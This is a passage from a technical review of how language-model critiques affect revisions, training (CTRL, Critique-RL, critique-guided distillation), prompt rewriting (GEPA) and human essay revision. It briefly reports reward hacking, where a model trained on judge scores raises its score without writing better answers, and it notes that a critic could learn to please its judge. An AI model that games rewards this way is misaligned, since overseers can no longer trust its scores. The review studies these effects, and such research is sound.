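The figures are also less certain because GPT-5 both produced the critic's training data (the scores, reasons, suggestions and rewrites) and judged the critic's own rewrites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped filter the training data, but only by checking that their scores matched GPT-5's. The critic may therefore have learned to make the kinds of changes that GPT-5 scores highly, which can happen with any judge that has consistent biases. "Improved" refers to one criterion at a time, so an answer that became clearer would count as improved even if its final result was still wrong or the rewrite made it worse in another respect.

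### Critiques of two drafts at once

The revision test in *EnGRICH* relied less on a judge's opinion. Its critics are judges that compare two answers, explain the strengths and weaknesses of both, and choose one. An answering model wrote eight drafts for each question. The judge picked two in a knockout contest and wrote a critique of the pair. The answering model then combined the two drafts into one final answer. Its instructions allowed it to change only what the critique mentioned, so it could not solve the problem again from scratch.

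The questions included 500 mathematics problems, 164 programming tasks and 500 open-ended requests. A program checked the mathematical answers and ran tests on the code, while GPT-5.5 compared each final answer to an open-ended request with a fixed reference answer. Two editors each improved answers more with *EnGRICH*'s critiques than with those of three other judges, which the researchers had trained from the same starting model by other methods.

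These gains are measured against a single direct answer, whereas the procedure had eight drafts to choose from. Zhang and colleagues found, with four drafts, that a judge can raise the average score considerably just by choosing well. The test has no condition that stops after the choice, so how much the critique and editing added is unknown. Comparing the judges with one another is fairer because they all started from the same drafts, but each then worked on the pair it had picked, and a better judge would pick better drafts as well as write better critiques.

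### Paying the critic by results

When a critique is meant to improve an answer, the critic can be trained with a reward based on the quality of the revised answer. *RL4F* (2023), an early example, first trained a small critic on examples of critiques, then continued with reinforcement learning on ordinary task data. GPT-3 made the revisions and was not trained further. This method doesn't require anyone to specify what a good critique looks like.

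Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, give the clearest account of how such a reward works. Their method, CTRL, deals with programming problems. The critic reads a problem and a program and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The answering model revises the program, and the computer runs it against a set of tests. The reward R is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. For each program the critic writes a group of critiques, and each critique gets a score relative to its group:

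advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of one faulty program, and only the first leads to a revision that passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The first critique gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and the others get about −0.6 each. Training then makes critiques like the first more likely and critiques like the others less likely. If all four revisions pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

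The critic can use test results only during training, and afterwards it has to judge a program by reading it. The table gives the results of one revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The answering model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, solved 7.88 per cent of the problems before revision. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Critic | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled | Solved after revision |
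|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| Trained only on example critiques | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| Trained with the revision reward | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

GPT-4o's critiques repaired slightly more programs than the trained critic's, but the trained critic had the better overall result because its critiques spoiled fewer than half as many programs. Imitating good critiques was not enough, since a critic trained only to do that repaired more programs than the untrained critic but also spoiled more.

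The difference grew over several rounds. After five, the pass rate was 16.24 per cent with the trained critic and 12.48 per cent with GPT-4o as the critic. Xie and colleagues describe the best result as a relative improvement of 106.1 per cent, or 8.4 percentage points. On MBPP+, an easier set where 77.83 per cent of the first programs were right, five rounds raised the pass rate by less than one point with the trained critic and lowered it by more than three with GPT-4o. The trained critic also helped a stronger answering model, raising GPT-4o's own pass rate on CodeContests from 20.61 to 25.45 per cent. On a third set of problems, though, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic than with the trained one.

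Part of the gain may come from starting again. Revisions made with the trained critic resembled the old program less than those made with self-written critiques (an average similarity of 0.31 against 0.48). The example critiques in the first stage of training recommended starting again when a program failed completely, an approach that had helped İşcan's very small models. In their main results, Xie and colleagues compare critics with one another and with the first attempt, but not with an equal number of fresh attempts.

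### Choosing what to reward

A small change in the reward can turn a critic timid or reckless. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three versions on school mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Each version depends on whether the answer was right before and after revision:

| Before → after | Final answer right | Change in correctness | Bonus for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
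| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. It spoiled fewer right answers but did not get much better at repairing wrong ones. These two rewards rank the critiques of any given answer in the same order, because the critic can't affect whether the first attempt was right. With the bonus for repairs, the critic became aggressive. It repaired more wrong answers but still spoiled too many right ones. This is unsurprising, since a repair earns 1.0 in the table and spoiling a right answer loses only 0.2, so a critic could spoil five right answers for each repair and break even.

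Xi and colleagues traced both problems to the same cause. As training went on, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind. Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward only for judging the original answer correctly, without any revision. In the second, it also gets a reward when a revision succeeds, and a penalty keeps it from drifting far from what it learned in the first. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9.02 per cent on the kinds of problem used in training and 5.70 per cent on others. The remedy suggests that learning to give advice doesn't teach a critic to judge, even though it needs both skills. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both the verdict and the revision.

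Rewards of this kind also depend a good deal on luck. The answering model might fail to follow a sound critique, or fix the fault despite a poor one. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reduces this noise by having the answering model revise five times with each critique, and rewards critiques whose revisions a judge prefers. The paper concedes that five may be too few. If each revision is counted only as better or not, the estimated success rate of a critique that helps 60 per cent of the time has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 22 percentage points.

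Even with more revisions, the scores would not show which of the critic's remarks had helped. Suppose a critic complains about the tone of the boiler answer, and the model ignores the complaint but adds a price. If the score rises, a reward based on it credits the remark about tone. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tried to prevent this in creative writing and research reports, where no test can decide whether a revision succeeded. Their judge reads the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It rates whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the model acted on it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the critique and the revision kept to the request. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

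Before training anything, Kim and colleagues tested whether better-looking critiques lead to better revisions. They kept the first answer and the answering model fixed and replaced a small critic with larger ones. A judge rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average the revisions improved hardly any more. When they kept the critique fixed and used a larger answering model, it followed the advice more closely and the revisions improved much more. A critique's value therefore depends on the model that uses it. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained with this reward for one particular answering model produced better results than an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic. The reward still comes from a judge, so the critic could learn to satisfy the judge without helping the answering model.

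### Missed faults and invented faults

Critics find faults most reliably when they are obvious. Lan and colleagues had human annotators sort the errors in answers to nine kinds of task. Obvious errors, such as a wrong word in a translation, made up 75 per cent of the errors in poor answers, while subtle ones, such as a slight misreading of the context, made up 48 per cent of those in good answers. GPT-4, given expert critiques for comparison, rated the models' critiques at 5.14 out of 10 for poor answers and 4.66 for good ones. A critic is therefore less help to a strong writer, whose remaining errors are harder to see.

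The subject makes an even bigger difference. Critiques of translations, summaries, chat and similar texts averaged 4.92, while those of mathematics and code averaged 3.19. Across all tasks, the most common failures were missing an error and giving a poor suggestion or none. Marking a correct passage as wrong was a separate, less common failure.

Critics can also reach a correct verdict while missing the main faults. In *EnGRICH*, when the smaller judge chose the better answer, its main arguments still matched those of human critics poorly (0.5 or less on a scale where 1 is perfect) in 28 per cent of cases. The figure for a judge with 12 billion parameters was 17 per cent. An editor who relied on these poorly matched critiques would work on the wrong things.

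Invented faults may be less common than missed ones, but they can undo good work. Xie and colleagues' figures allow a rough measure of how often, if the damage is counted as a share of the programs that were right to begin with:

| Critic | Hard problems (CodeContests) | Easier problems (MBPP+) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | 23% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5.4% |
| Trained with the revision reward | 11% | 1.8% |

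The answering model causes some of this damage itself, since it can break a program while following a valid criticism. Still, both untrained critics did about five times as much damage on the hard problems. A critic that can't solve a problem has trouble recognising a correct solution, especially an unfamiliar one.

Critics also flag faults that don't exist when several answers are acceptable. In a sentence about technology and national security, Chang and colleagues' critic correctly flagged a missing phrase. The model added "a foundation for". The critic proposed "a safeguard for" instead, then proposed the first phrase again in the next round, although both were good Chinese. The researchers suspect that the training data listed too few of the possible corrections, and suggest keeping a record of earlier versions to break such cycles.

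Asking for several critiques can also filter out invented faults, which vary more from one critique to the next than real ones do. Chang and colleagues had their critic examine the same attempt four times and kept only the edits that at least three of the resulting revisions shared. With the untrained answering model, precision rose from 47.62 to 54.78, while recall fell only from 42.22 to 39.98. This filter would not remove a mistake that the critic makes every time.

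## Training and prompt-rewriting experiments: whether critiques improve later answers

A critique normally helps only the answer it describes. It might lead the model to add a price and an estimate of savings to its answer about a boiler, but the next homeowner, who asks about a heat pump, would get the same vague promises. To improve later answers as well, researchers use critiques to train the answering model or rewrite its instructions, then test the model without a critic.

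### How a model learns from a score and from a text

Reinforcement learning needs only the score. GRPO, the version that most of these studies use, trains the model to favour answers that score above the average for a group of answers to the same question. CTRL did this with critiques in place of answers. GRPO does not use any critique that the judge writes alongside the score.

Training on written feedback usually relies on distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher can be a copy of the student whose prompt also contains the feedback. The student writes an answer from the question alone. At every token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so that the student eventually writes as though it had read the feedback.

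A common measure of the gap between them at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(student) × ln(p(student) / p(teacher)),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "A new boiler will" the student gives "save" a probability of 0.8 and "cost" a probability of 0.2. The teacher has read advice to mention prices, and gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The gap is

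0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33,

and it reaches zero when the two agree. A score supplies one number for the whole answer, while distillation supplies a target for every token.

### Reusable advice compared with a score

Ye and colleagues compared the two methods using the same judge model and the same rubrics. For reinforcement learning, the judge discussed each criterion and rated the answer from 1 to 10, and GRPO used only the rating. For distillation, the judge became a "coach":

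1. The student writes eight answers to a request.
2. The coach compares each answer with the rubric and writes general advice for similar requests.
3. The teacher, a copy of the untrained student, reads the advice and the request and computes its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The coach is prompted to give "reusable strategies and patterns", not details about the current answer. "Give the price of a new boiler" would be too specific, but "support any promise of savings with a figure" would also apply to the heat-pump question.

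The training data were 7,500 requests from real conversations, each with a rubric written by GPT-4o. The tests used another 250 requests and four benchmarks that were not part of the training. In the table, the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and the other two columns range from 0 to 100.

| Model | Judge or coach | Trained on | New requests | AlpacaEval | WildBench | ArenaHard | Creative writing |
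|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | Nothing | 78.1 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained copy | Score | 79.2 | 37.3 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained copy | Advice | 80.0 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | Score | 80.4 | 38.2 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | Advice | 80.7 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | None | Nothing | 75.7 | 43.6 | 39.0 | 21.8 | 78.7 |
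| OLMo-3-7B | Untrained copy | Score | 76.0 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Untrained copy | Advice | 77.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 26.2 | 78.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | Score | 76.8 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 77.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | Advice | 78.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 25.1 | 78.0 |

Advice did better than the score in 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one, and did worse by 0.8 points in the other, which tested Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval with feedback from GPT-4o. Advice led by 0.3 to 1.4 points on new requests of the kind used in training and by 2.8 to 5.9 points on WildBench. GPT-4o graded all the tests, though Ye and colleagues report the same trends with a stronger grader. The figures average the three best versions saved during each training run, which inflates the results for both methods.

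The order reversed on the requests used in training, where the model trained on scores improved more. Ye and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without writing better answers.

Advice from GPT-4o, the stronger model, did not clearly produce better results than advice from the untrained copy. On the four benchmarks not used in training, GPT-4o's advice led to lower results in six of eight comparisons. If precise criticism of each answer were the main source of the gains, GPT-4o should have had an advantage.

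The comparison between score and advice also changes the training method, from reinforcement learning to distillation. The advantage of advice could therefore come from the text, from having a target for every token, or from staying close to a teacher that already writes well. To isolate the text's effect, an experiment has to use distillation in every condition and change only what the teacher reads.

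### Changing the text and keeping the method

Ye and colleagues ran such a test with a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, and Qwen3-4B as its coach. They also measured results on IFEval, a benchmark for following explicit instructions, to see whether the training damaged other abilities.

| What the teacher read | New requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| One of nine fixed directives | 66.3 | 68.5 |
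| The full critique, with its score | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| The rubric alone | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Reusable advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| No teacher; reinforcement learning on the score | 67.7 | 67.6 |

Reusable advice gained 3.8 points, and the rubric alone gained 3.3, although it contains no feedback on the student's answer. The full critique did slightly worse than the rubric. In *RefineBench*, too, most of the gain came from seeing the checklist. The table gives no margin of error, so the order of results half a point apart is uncertain.

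Reusable advice had a clearer advantage on IFEval, where the rubric and the full critique lowered the student's results by 2.4 and 3.4 points. Ye and colleagues suggest that a teacher that has just read an evaluation starts to write like an evaluator, and the student learns to do the same. Turning the critique into advice may therefore have helped mainly by preventing these drops. When the researchers also showed the teacher the student's old answer, training broke down within a few steps.

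The coach chose from nine fixed directives, such as "Improve factual accuracy and correctness of claims." One of the nine was that no significant improvement was needed, and the advice stayed empty if the coach failed to pick any. The advice therefore had ten possible values, as many as a score from 1 to 10. The directives added 1.5 points, about half as much as reinforcement learning on the score. Short written advice is therefore not necessarily more useful than a number, although the two conditions also differ in training method.

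The study has no placebo, such as advice that the coach wrote about a different request. Some of the advice the paper prints is very broad, for example to prioritise accuracy and clarity when answering factual questions. Advice that general might work just as well with the wrong request. If so, the student would be learning good habits from the coach and would not need a critique of its own answers.

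In Song and colleagues' experiments, the student learned from revised answers. The model answers a question, a judge criticises the answer, and the model tries again with the critique in view. Training then makes the better second attempts more likely in response to the original question alone. The weight of each second attempt is

advantage = reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts.

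Suppose a model solves a puzzle on one in eight first attempts and on all of its second attempts. GRPO would normally compare each second attempt with the average reward of the second attempts, so each would get 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing from its success. If each is compared with the average of the first attempts instead, it gets 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

In a second method, Song and colleagues trained the model to predict the judge's critique of its answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. They argue that this helps most on hard problems, where success is rare, because every failed attempt still comes with a critique. If a model succeeds with probability ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to get a usable signal from the reward, or about 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.1 per cent.

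The student was Llama-3.1-8B and the judge was a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The table shows scores for first answers, without feedback. Puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages, and writing scores are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on the score | Critiques in view, no distillation | Distilled second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
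| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The mathematics results come from training on a problem set called DAPO, and training on a different set gave similar results. The gains over plain scores were very large on the puzzles, where the training and test questions were alike, but only two to four points on MATH500.

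The fourth column shows that when ordinary reinforcement learning covered both attempts, the model learned to use the critique on its second attempt, but its first answers were usually no better than after training on the score alone. The Binary Matrix puzzle was a striking exception. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a similar method, Critique-GRPO, which adds answers revised with a critique to the group but trains only on whether they are right. Critique-GRPO lowered a small model's average on six mathematics tests from 34.07 to 31.85.

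To test whether the critique's content mattered, Song and colleagues replaced the judge's critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, and left the rest of the distillation method unchanged. On Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, the model learned less from this verdict than from the critique. The paper shows the results as learning curves, without final numbers. They are still better evidence that the content helps than the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, because that comparison also changed the training method.

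The result does not show that the text has to be a critique. The judge was nearly 30 times the size of the student, so its critiques could pass on knowledge the student lacked, as in the revision experiments. A worked solution from the same judge might have taught the student as much. Even generic feedback could have prompted the student to check its reasoning, which the verdict did not do.

### The generic-feedback control

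*Recovering Reliable Supervision* does include generic feedback. It starts from a weakness of distillation with a larger teacher, in which the student writes a solution and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. Once the student has made a mistake, the teacher tends to continue from it. The researchers cut off wrong solutions at several points and had the teacher finish them. On problems the teacher could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82 per cent when it started from scratch to 29 per cent at the last cut. In half of its failures at that cut, the teacher gave the same wrong answer as the student.

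Yet the teacher could still recognise mistakes. When it listed errors without seeing the official answer, another model judged 73 to 81 per cent of them to be real, and the share did not fall as the solutions became harder to rescue. The paper's method, CriticOPD, therefore uses the teacher as a critic:

1. The student writes a solution, and a program compares its answer with the official one.
2. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the solution and the official answer. It quotes each faulty sentence and says what is wrong and what to do instead.
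3. The student keeps its work up to the end of the paragraph with the last listed error, reads the critique and the official answer, and writes the rest again.
4. The teacher supplies its probabilities for the new text with the same feedback in view, and the student learns from them without seeing the feedback.

With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on the six mathematics tests to 54.65, from 50.08 with ordinary distillation. Qwen3-0.6B's average rose from 34.80 to 38.86. In the next table, only the feedback differs, for one training run of the larger student.

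| Feedback during training | Average on six tests |
|---|---|
| None; ordinary distillation | 50.18 |
| The official answer alone | 48.67 |
| Generic feedback | 53.11 |
| The critique alone | 53.72 |
| The critique and the official answer | 54.57 |

The generic feedback was always "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." It produced a gain of 2.93 points, 67 per cent of the 4.39 points gained with the full feedback. Over three training runs, the share was 61 per cent. The critique on its own was only 0.61 points better than the generic message, and results can differ by about half a point between runs by chance.

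In the generic condition, the student still began its rewrite just after the last error the critic had found, so it benefited from the error's location but got no explanation. The experiment therefore measures only how much the explanation helped, not how much the critic helped overall.

The student performed worse after receiving only the official answer. The researchers suggest that it learned to state answers without deriving them. To help the student with new problems, a critique may need to explain a step as well as contain the right information.

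The advantage of specific feedback also depended on how long the answers could be. After training with CriticOPD, the student wrote about 10,200 tokens per answer, compared with 5,300 after ordinary distillation. The version trained on generic feedback wrote answers about as long as CriticOPD's on AIME. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it scored 1.78 points lower than CriticOPD on average. When the researchers counted any answer over 16,000 tokens as wrong, it scored slightly higher, at 50.86 compared with 50.32.

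### When training discards the critique

In reinforcement learning, a critique can help only by changing the score. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training two small models with GRPO, using the critique-first, score-first and verdict-only prompts described earlier. They trained each model with each of two judges. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the results on four sets of medical and scientific questions, which gave 16 settings for comparing the three prompts.

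Score-first had the highest average in 12 of the 16, including two ties. The advantage came almost entirely from the smaller judge, as the means of the published results show (out of 100, over both models and all four tests):

| Judge during training | Critique-first | Verdict-only | Score-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1 | 34.9 | 35.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.2 | 35.0 | 35.3 |

With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, scoring first was best or tied for best in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B, it was best or tied in only four, and the average difference between the two orders was negligible. These results support Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a weak judge's critique can distort its verdict, and they give developers with a capable judge little reason to prefer either order.

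Writing a critique first also had no clear advantage over writing none. It gave the better result in seven settings, the plain verdict in eight, and they tied in one. With the small judge, score-first did better than verdict-only, which is harder to explain because in both cases the judge decides before it writes anything. Chiang and Lee conjecture that a judge that scores first picks a score it can easily explain, and this may apply here too.

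A further experiment, with the larger Qwen2.5-7B as both student and judge, was inconclusive. Score-first beat critique-first on three of the four tests, but by 0.9 points or less, and lost the fourth by 3.5, so critique-first did slightly better on average.

The amount of detail in the score seemed to matter more with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Ratings from 0 to 10 led to better results than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 settings overall, and in seven of the eight that used GPT-OSS-20B. One likely reason is that ratings give partial credit and so produce fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal scores. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject.

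Ties cannot be the whole explanation, though. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers, 69.4 per cent of pairs tied under verdict-only judging and 34.8 per cent under critique-first judging, but the trained models did about equally well on both medical tests.

Ye and colleagues use a small simulation to illustrate how rounding scores discards information. A model had to learn how often to use each of 200 tokens. When trained on scores with five levels, it learned to treat all the top-scoring tokens alike. When trained with direct guidance, it learned the finer differences between them. But the simulation assumed that the guidance conveyed all the target frequencies, so it cannot show that a written critique would do the same.

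In their rating prompt, Zhang and colleagues also asked for missing requirements and put the score first. The improvement in training could therefore come from the scale, the request for missing requirements, or the position of the score.

The published results allow a comparison in which both prompts put the score first. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings still beat true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, so the order does not explain their advantage there. With Qwen2.5-3B, ratings lost in all eight. The comparison does not separate the effect of the rating scale from the effect of the instruction to name faults.

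### Rewriting the instructions

A developer can also keep the model as it is and improve its prompt, which is the only option for someone who uses a commercial model and cannot train it. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that does this automatically. It starts with a simple prompt and divides its examples into a set for feedback and a set for comparing prompts. Then it repeats these steps:

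1. Choose a prompt to improve. The program finds the best prompt for each comparison example, drops any prompt that another one dominates, and picks at random from the rest. Prompts that lead on more examples have a better chance.
2. Run the chosen prompt on a small batch of feedback examples and record what the model did.
3. Collect a score and a text for each example. The text can be a compiler's error message, a list of failed rubric items or an explanation by a human grader.
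4. Give a language model the prompt, the record, the scores and the text. It works out which instructions caused the successes and failures, and writes a new prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score rises, test it on all the comparison examples and add it to the pool; otherwise discard it.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average score on the comparison examples. If a system has several prompts, such as one for searching and one for answering, the program improves them in turn.

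One of these systems answers questions that need facts from several documents. Its initial prompt for the second search only named the input and output fields. The rewritten prompt included an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. This resembles the reusable advice in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but here the advice stays in the prompt, where a person can read it.

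Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Figures are test scores out of 100.

| Task | Initial prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
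| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GEPA improved the average by 9.62 points and GRPO by 3.68, although GRPO led by six points on AIME. The AIME result is plausible if a prompt can convey what a task requires but cannot give the model much new mathematical skill. GEPA averaged 3,936 model runs per task, each on a single example, while GRPO used 24,000. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, so their benefit was not limited to Qwen3-8B.

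Rewriting a prompt can raise a model's test score without improving its reasoning. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. The new prompt required the model to give only a boxed final answer after its reasoning. Responses also became 30 per cent faster. Marking relied on an exact match, so part of the gain may have come from answers that were easier to mark.

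### Whether prompt rewriting needs the feedback text

We can't tell how much the written feedback contributed by comparing GEPA with GRPO, because GEPA changes the prompt while GRPO changes the model. MIPROv2 is a closer comparison because it also rewrites prompts, though it searches for them differently. It relies mainly on overall scores to choose instructions and worked examples, and it improved Qwen3-8B's average by 2.61 points.

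GEPA's method of choosing which prompt to improve also has a large effect. On four of the tasks, Agrawal and colleagues kept the feedback but always improved the prompt with the highest average score, instead of drawing from those that scored best on particular examples, and the gain fell from 12.44 points to 6.05. About half of GEPA's improvement on these tasks therefore depended on how it used scores to select prompts. The paper's main experiments do not test GEPA with scores but no feedback text, which would measure the text's contribution directly.

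Later work has changed other parts of the loop. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) changes which examples supply the feedback. It replaces at most one example in a batch of three with one that targets a known weakness of the prompt. With the same budget, this gave higher average scores on the comparison examples in six benchmarks. An earlier version that chose the whole batch by difficulty and coverage found better prompts at first but did not reliably finish ahead. Chen, Wang and Chen point out that a revision can fix the errors in its batch and still make the prompt worse on other examples. The loop passed on the feedback text however the examples were chosen, so the study shows the benefit of choosing examples well but doesn't test whether describing their faults helps.

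*Feedback Descent* (2025) replaces the score with a comparison between two candidates and a written reason for the preference. It matched GEPA at improving prompts and beat GRPO in the paper's own tests. When Song and colleagues ran it with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 8.25 on LitBench, compared with 6.83 for reinforcement learning on the score, but only 5.5 per cent on Knights and Knaves, slightly below the untrained model. Text feedback cannot improve a prompt much if the model lacks the skill to follow better instructions.

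*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) comes closest to testing whether the text of a critique helps. It compares rewriting a prompt based on feedback with simply asking a model to improve the prompt. Using feedback usually worked better. On multistep arithmetic, its advantage was significant even when both methods used a validation set to select prompts, which suggests that selecting prompts by score could not fully replace feedback. On Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles, the advantage was significant only without that selection step.

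The same study then gave the critic wrong answers as its reference. If critiques work by showing the rewriting model how to change the prompt, critiques based on wrong answers should make the prompt worse. The resulting prompts were not significantly worse. This does not prove that there was no difference, but it suggests that feedback can help without being correct, perhaps by showing the rewriting model what the task involves or by leading it to try something new. Developers therefore cannot conclude that critiques were right just because a prompt improved after them.

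## Studies of people revising their writing with model feedback

People can use a critique in ways that the models in the earlier experiments could not. If the feedback on the boiler answer is to add a price, a human writer can ring an installer and ask. A person can also reject a suggestion or remember it for the next piece of writing. Experiments with people therefore have to measure separately whether feedback improves the second draft and whether it improves writing on a new task done without feedback.

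### Asking how to reach a higher level

In Bai and colleagues' tool, iRULER, users can ask why a text received its level, why it didn't receive a different one, and how to reach a target level. The "how to" prompt tells the model to focus on the rubric wording that separates the current level from the target. The model must check whether each possible edit is "absolutely necessary to meet the criteria of the target score" and justify the edit by referring to the rubric's language. The target can also be lower than the current level, in which case the model makes the writing worse.

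Bai and colleagues tested the tool on 48 fluent English speakers, mostly students in their early twenties. Each participant revised four essays written by learners of English, rather than their own work. The essays were about 200 words long and of middling quality (about 60 out of 100). Participants revised the first essay without help, the next two with one of three kinds of feedback, and the last without help again. Each kind of feedback went to 16 people.

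GPT-4.1 wrote the feedback and also scored each essay twice, once with a single overall judgement and once criterion by criterion (the rubric score). The table gives average gains in points out of 100. The last column uses the rubric score and shows each group's unaided gain on the last essay minus its unaided gain on the first.

| Feedback | What participants saw | Gain with feedback, overall judgement | Gain with feedback, rubric score | Change in unaided gain |
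|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | A total score and a comment of two or three sentences | 16.1 | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| Read-only rubric | The rubric, with a score for each criterion and no reasons | 19.2 | 23.8 | 6.3 |
| iRULER | The same rubric and scores, with "why", "why not" and "how to" | 26.7 | 30.8 | 9.7 |

With feedback, the iRULER group gained 10.6 or 14.6 points more than the free-text group, depending on the scorer. It led the read-only rubric group by about 7 points on both measures. Only the lead on the overall judgement met the strict threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.002) that Bai and colleagues set to allow for their many comparisons.

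The read-only rubric is the closest condition to a plain score, so the 7 points are a rough estimate of what the explanations and suggested edits added. This difference doesn't show whether participants understood the explanations or just accepted the edits. The other two groups could also get edits, but they had to ask for them in a chat box. One participant with the read-only rubric expanded the essay's content after a low score, but didn't know the words needed to improve the vocabulary, a weakness the score had shown.

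To check the scoring, two English tutors scored half of the 192 revised essays without knowing which feedback had produced which essay. Their totals agreed closely with the rubric score (a weighted kappa of 0.88) and somewhat less closely with the overall judgement (0.76). Agreement on single criteria was lower, from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use. Accuracy matters most for content, since one participant complained that the tool's suggestions kept lengthening the text without adding anything. High agreement across the essays also doesn't show that the tutors would have found the same score differences between the three groups.

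The last column of the table is the evidence that skill carried over. All three groups improved more on the last essay than on the first, and some of that was probably practice. Practice is unlikely to explain why the iRULER group's improvement was 5.5 points larger than the free-text group's. But the last essay came at the end of the same one-hour session, on a topic the participants had already worked on. GPT-4.1 also marked it by the same criteria, so the participants may have learned what earns a high score from GPT-4.1. Nobody tested them again later or asked them to write something new.

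### Second drafts in the classroom

The classroom trials are larger, and in most of them the students revised their own work. Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, had 459 secondary-school students write an argumentative essay in English, which was a foreign language for them. One group revised with feedback from GPT-3.5, and the other revised without any. An automated scorer then measured the improvement. The usual measure of such effects is Cohen's d,

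d = (mean with feedback − mean without feedback) / standard deviation.

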